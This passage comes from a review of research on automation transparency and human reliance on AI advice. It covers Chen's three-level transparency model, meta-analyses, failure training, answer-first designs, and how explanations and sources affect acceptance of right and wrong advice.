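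These results do not show that transparency cancels the lumberjack effect, because they do not include a test of failure at the lower degree of automation. People with the recommending aid and the side view might still have recovered worse than people with a detection aid. A test of Wickens's full prediction needs the usual four measurements plus routine and failure performance at the higher degree with transparency.

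Wickens also had to combine two experiments to reach 48 participants, so at most 24 people with the side view faced the first failure. The benefit may still extend beyond beginners, since Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) report in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* that the aid and the side view helped both novice and professional controllers.

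The side view showed altitudes, so it would have helped less if the aid had recommended a turn towards another aircraft at the same height. It also showed controllers little about how the aid reached its recommendation. Wickens counts a clear display of the underlying data as transparency, but the same display could help a controller working without any aid.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model that many later experiments have used. They wrote it for the US Army, mainly with robots and planning software in mind. Its three levels are based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The table applies them to hospital software that recommends treatments.

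| Level | What the system shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed action | Give this antibiotic for a bacterial infection |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Fever and a high white cell count; no known allergy |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is | 80% chance that the fever falls within two days |

A clinician who knows that the patient once reacted badly to the drug can spot the mistake at level 2, because the software lists no allergy. But if the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples, the software's reasoning will look sound at every level. Transparency about how a system uses its data does not reveal false data, which were the problem in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

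Designers do not always need to show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

They did not expect transparency to increase trust in general, because people who can see how a system works should trust it less if it is unreliable. They expected workload to increase, since people have more to read, but thought designers could limit this by using well-integrated graphics and having the machine calculate the likely outcomes.

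### What the reviews found

Experiments have mostly not found the feared increase in workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that workload rose in only two. In one, people spent longer looking at the display. In the other, they rated the task as more physically demanding, perhaps because they had more text to read.

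Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance when people judged a machine's proposals or supervised it. But only nine of the experiments measured awareness, and several of those found no improvement. Twelve tested people who were not experts in the task.

In six of the 17 experiments, participants only watched the automation and never had to step in, so those experiments provide little evidence about recovery. The best evidence that transparency can improve how people handle failures without hurting routine performance comes from tasks in which people judged plans for several unmanned vehicles. In one of these experiments, people with more information accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. But in another experiment of this kind in the review, transparency made people slower to respond.

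Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) had earlier reviewed five experiments and, according to van de Merwe and colleagues, found signs that transparency helps people use automation accurately, but no consistent improvement in performance with more information.

A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) is more favourable to transparency. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that it covered both normal operation and automation failures, and found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps when the automation is right and hurts when it is wrong. The overall benefit therefore does not show how much transparency helps in a failure.

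Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) studied transparency with licensed nuclear operators, with mixed results. In two experiments, displays showed the activity of individual automatic controllers next to the components they controlled. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded to disturbances faster, detected more deviations in the plant and reported less workload. Their awareness improved only in the experiment where spoken messages explained what equipment had failed and why.

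In a third experiment, a system started up the whole plant by itself, and extra displays showed its past and current actions. The displays did not improve awareness, workload or task success. Operators with the displays also detected fewer deviations and checked less information. They may have been watching the displays instead of the plant.

Transparency helped with simple controllers but not with the highly automated system, where the lumberjack effect predicts people will need it most. This is discouraging for the hope that transparency can improve failure recovery without hurting routine performance. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, and they tested how people responded to disturbances in the plant, not to wrong advice.

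### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Shayne Loft's research group has measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of them, and 25% of its recommendations were wrong because it had overlooked or miscalculated something, such as the effect of rain on the route. On half of the missions, a detailed display showed which factors the aid had considered and what it had calculated. Any factor the aid had overlooked was missing from this display, so students could find the error by comparing the display with the map.

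The students accepted 91% of correct recommendations with the detailed display and 86% with a simpler one, according to figures that Tatasciore and colleagues corrected in 2025. They rejected wrong recommendations no more often with the detailed display. In 100 missions, 75 of them with correct advice, it would therefore add about four correct decisions, all in missions where the advice was correct. It also made decisions faster and lowered workload. The detailed display improved routine performance without any downside, but it left failure performance unchanged.

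Other experiments by the group suggest that transparency helps people catch errors mainly when they already expect them. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), participants knew in advance how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but it did not prevent them from accepting wrong advice when the aid was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people did not examine the more reliable aid's display closely enough. If so, transparency may help least with the rare failures of dependable automation. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people rejected less of the wrong advice when they had more information.

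Showing how confident an aid is might direct people's attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. About half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and they took longer. Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that showing pilots how confident the aid was made them less likely to follow wrong advice about icing. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time. Rejecting all of it was therefore a good strategy. If an aid's low-confidence advice were right 60% of the time, the same strategy would discard more good advice than bad.

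Pharmer and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of transparency in a simulated ship-steering task. The 72 students, who were told beforehand which rules the aid followed, complied with its advice more and manoeuvred more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. Confidence ratings again had no benefit. But the earlier aid ignored the collision rules, so students may have complied more because the advice had changed. Greater compliance is also a doubtful measure of success when the aid fails. The aid gave the wrong direction on four of the 32 trials that required a turn, and on those trials the students needed to comply less.

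### Leaving the choice to the person

A display helps only if people examine it, and people have more reason to examine it when they must choose an action themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this by separating information from recommendations. Participants again chose unmanned vehicles, with or without a recommendation, and the information on their screens was sometimes inaccurate.

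Without recommendations, participants were better at telling accurate from inaccurate information, but they took longer to decide and made less accurate decisions overall. Wickens had predicted that a lower degree of automation would reduce routine performance. Additional information significantly improved decision accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

Giving up some routine performance does not always protect against wrong output. It helped in the robotic arm experiment, where a guidance line replaced the autopilot, but in the Berlin life-support experiment students followed the wrong diagnosis about as often with every aid. The loss of routine performance is also avoidable, as the hint-giving tutor for Turkish pupils showed, although a hint is useful only to someone with time to work out the rest.

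### Practising failures

Training can also let people experience failures before a real one occurs. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 participants in a simulated process control task. Participants who experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. They still did not always check enough, and Bahner and colleagues concluded that the training reduces complacency but does not necessarily eliminate it.

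More checking helps only if people recognise what they see. Most of the Berlin students who were misled by the aid had looked at the evidence that it was wrong. Training might work better if it also taught people to interpret contradictory readings, but designers would then have to anticipate how the automation will fail. For example, a pilot who has practised with a frozen display may still be unprepared for a sensor that gives false but plausible values.

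A warning alone is easier to add but seems less effective, since many of those students followed the wrong diagnosis despite being warned. General training in AI did not prevent such errors among the physicians in Pakistan either.

Failure training also slows work after it ends, because people check more thoroughly. If it adds 10 seconds to each of 1,000 diagnoses, they take nearly three hours longer in total. That delay could be acceptable in a nuclear plant but excessive for software that sorts email. Too many failures in training could also teach people to distrust a system that is usually right, so failures should be rare enough that people learn the automation is fallible without concluding that it is useless.

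### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Designers of AI advice tools can require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this alongside two other ways to slow people down: making them wait for the AI's answer, and showing it only if they asked. In an experiment with 199 people, participants were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown the advice with an explanation.

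The designs that reduced this overreliance most were also the ones people liked least, so users may switch them off if they can. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The forced wait resembles the fixed delay before the automation acted in the Lorenz experiment.

Answering first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, but it made them less accurate on cases where the AI was right.

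In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered first. They were initially wrong when the AI was right in 171 decisions, and right when the AI was wrong in only 48. A design that made physicians more likely to keep their first answer, by the same amount in both situations, would therefore lose between three and four correct answers for each one it saved. It could still be worthwhile if the AI's errors were much more dangerous than the physicians' own.

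Those physicians gave up some correct answers even after committing to them. The trial had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it cannot show whether answering first kept physicians from giving up more. *AI Consilium* compared the two orders in a randomised trial and reported an average benefit, which does not show which order better protects physicians from wrong advice.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer also cannot help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. The AI's agreement then looks like independent confirmation, and the person has even less reason to check.

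### Explanations and sources from AI

Explaining an AI's answer can reveal a mistake or make it more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI also provided sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

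Similarly, the students with the detailed display accepted more correct advice but got no better at rejecting wrong advice. A fluent explanation can be even riskier than such a display, because a language model can write a plausible argument for a false answer, whereas the display left a visible gap where the aid had overlooked something.

The dermatology trial qualifies the finding on sources. Physicians with a correct answer usually kept it when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, but usually gave it up when one did. Sources may therefore help people reject answers the AI has invented, but mislead them when the AI has misread a real guideline or picked one that does not apply to the patient.

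The accuracy of an explanation can matter even when the advice is right. A person who accepts a correct answer for a wrong reason may apply the same reasoning to a later case without the AI and get it wrong. An experiment that scores only the assisted decisions will not detect that later error.

People also need time to use an explanation. If checking it takes as long as doing the task by hand, a busy lawyer will probably skip the check, and the explanation will then make the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to find.
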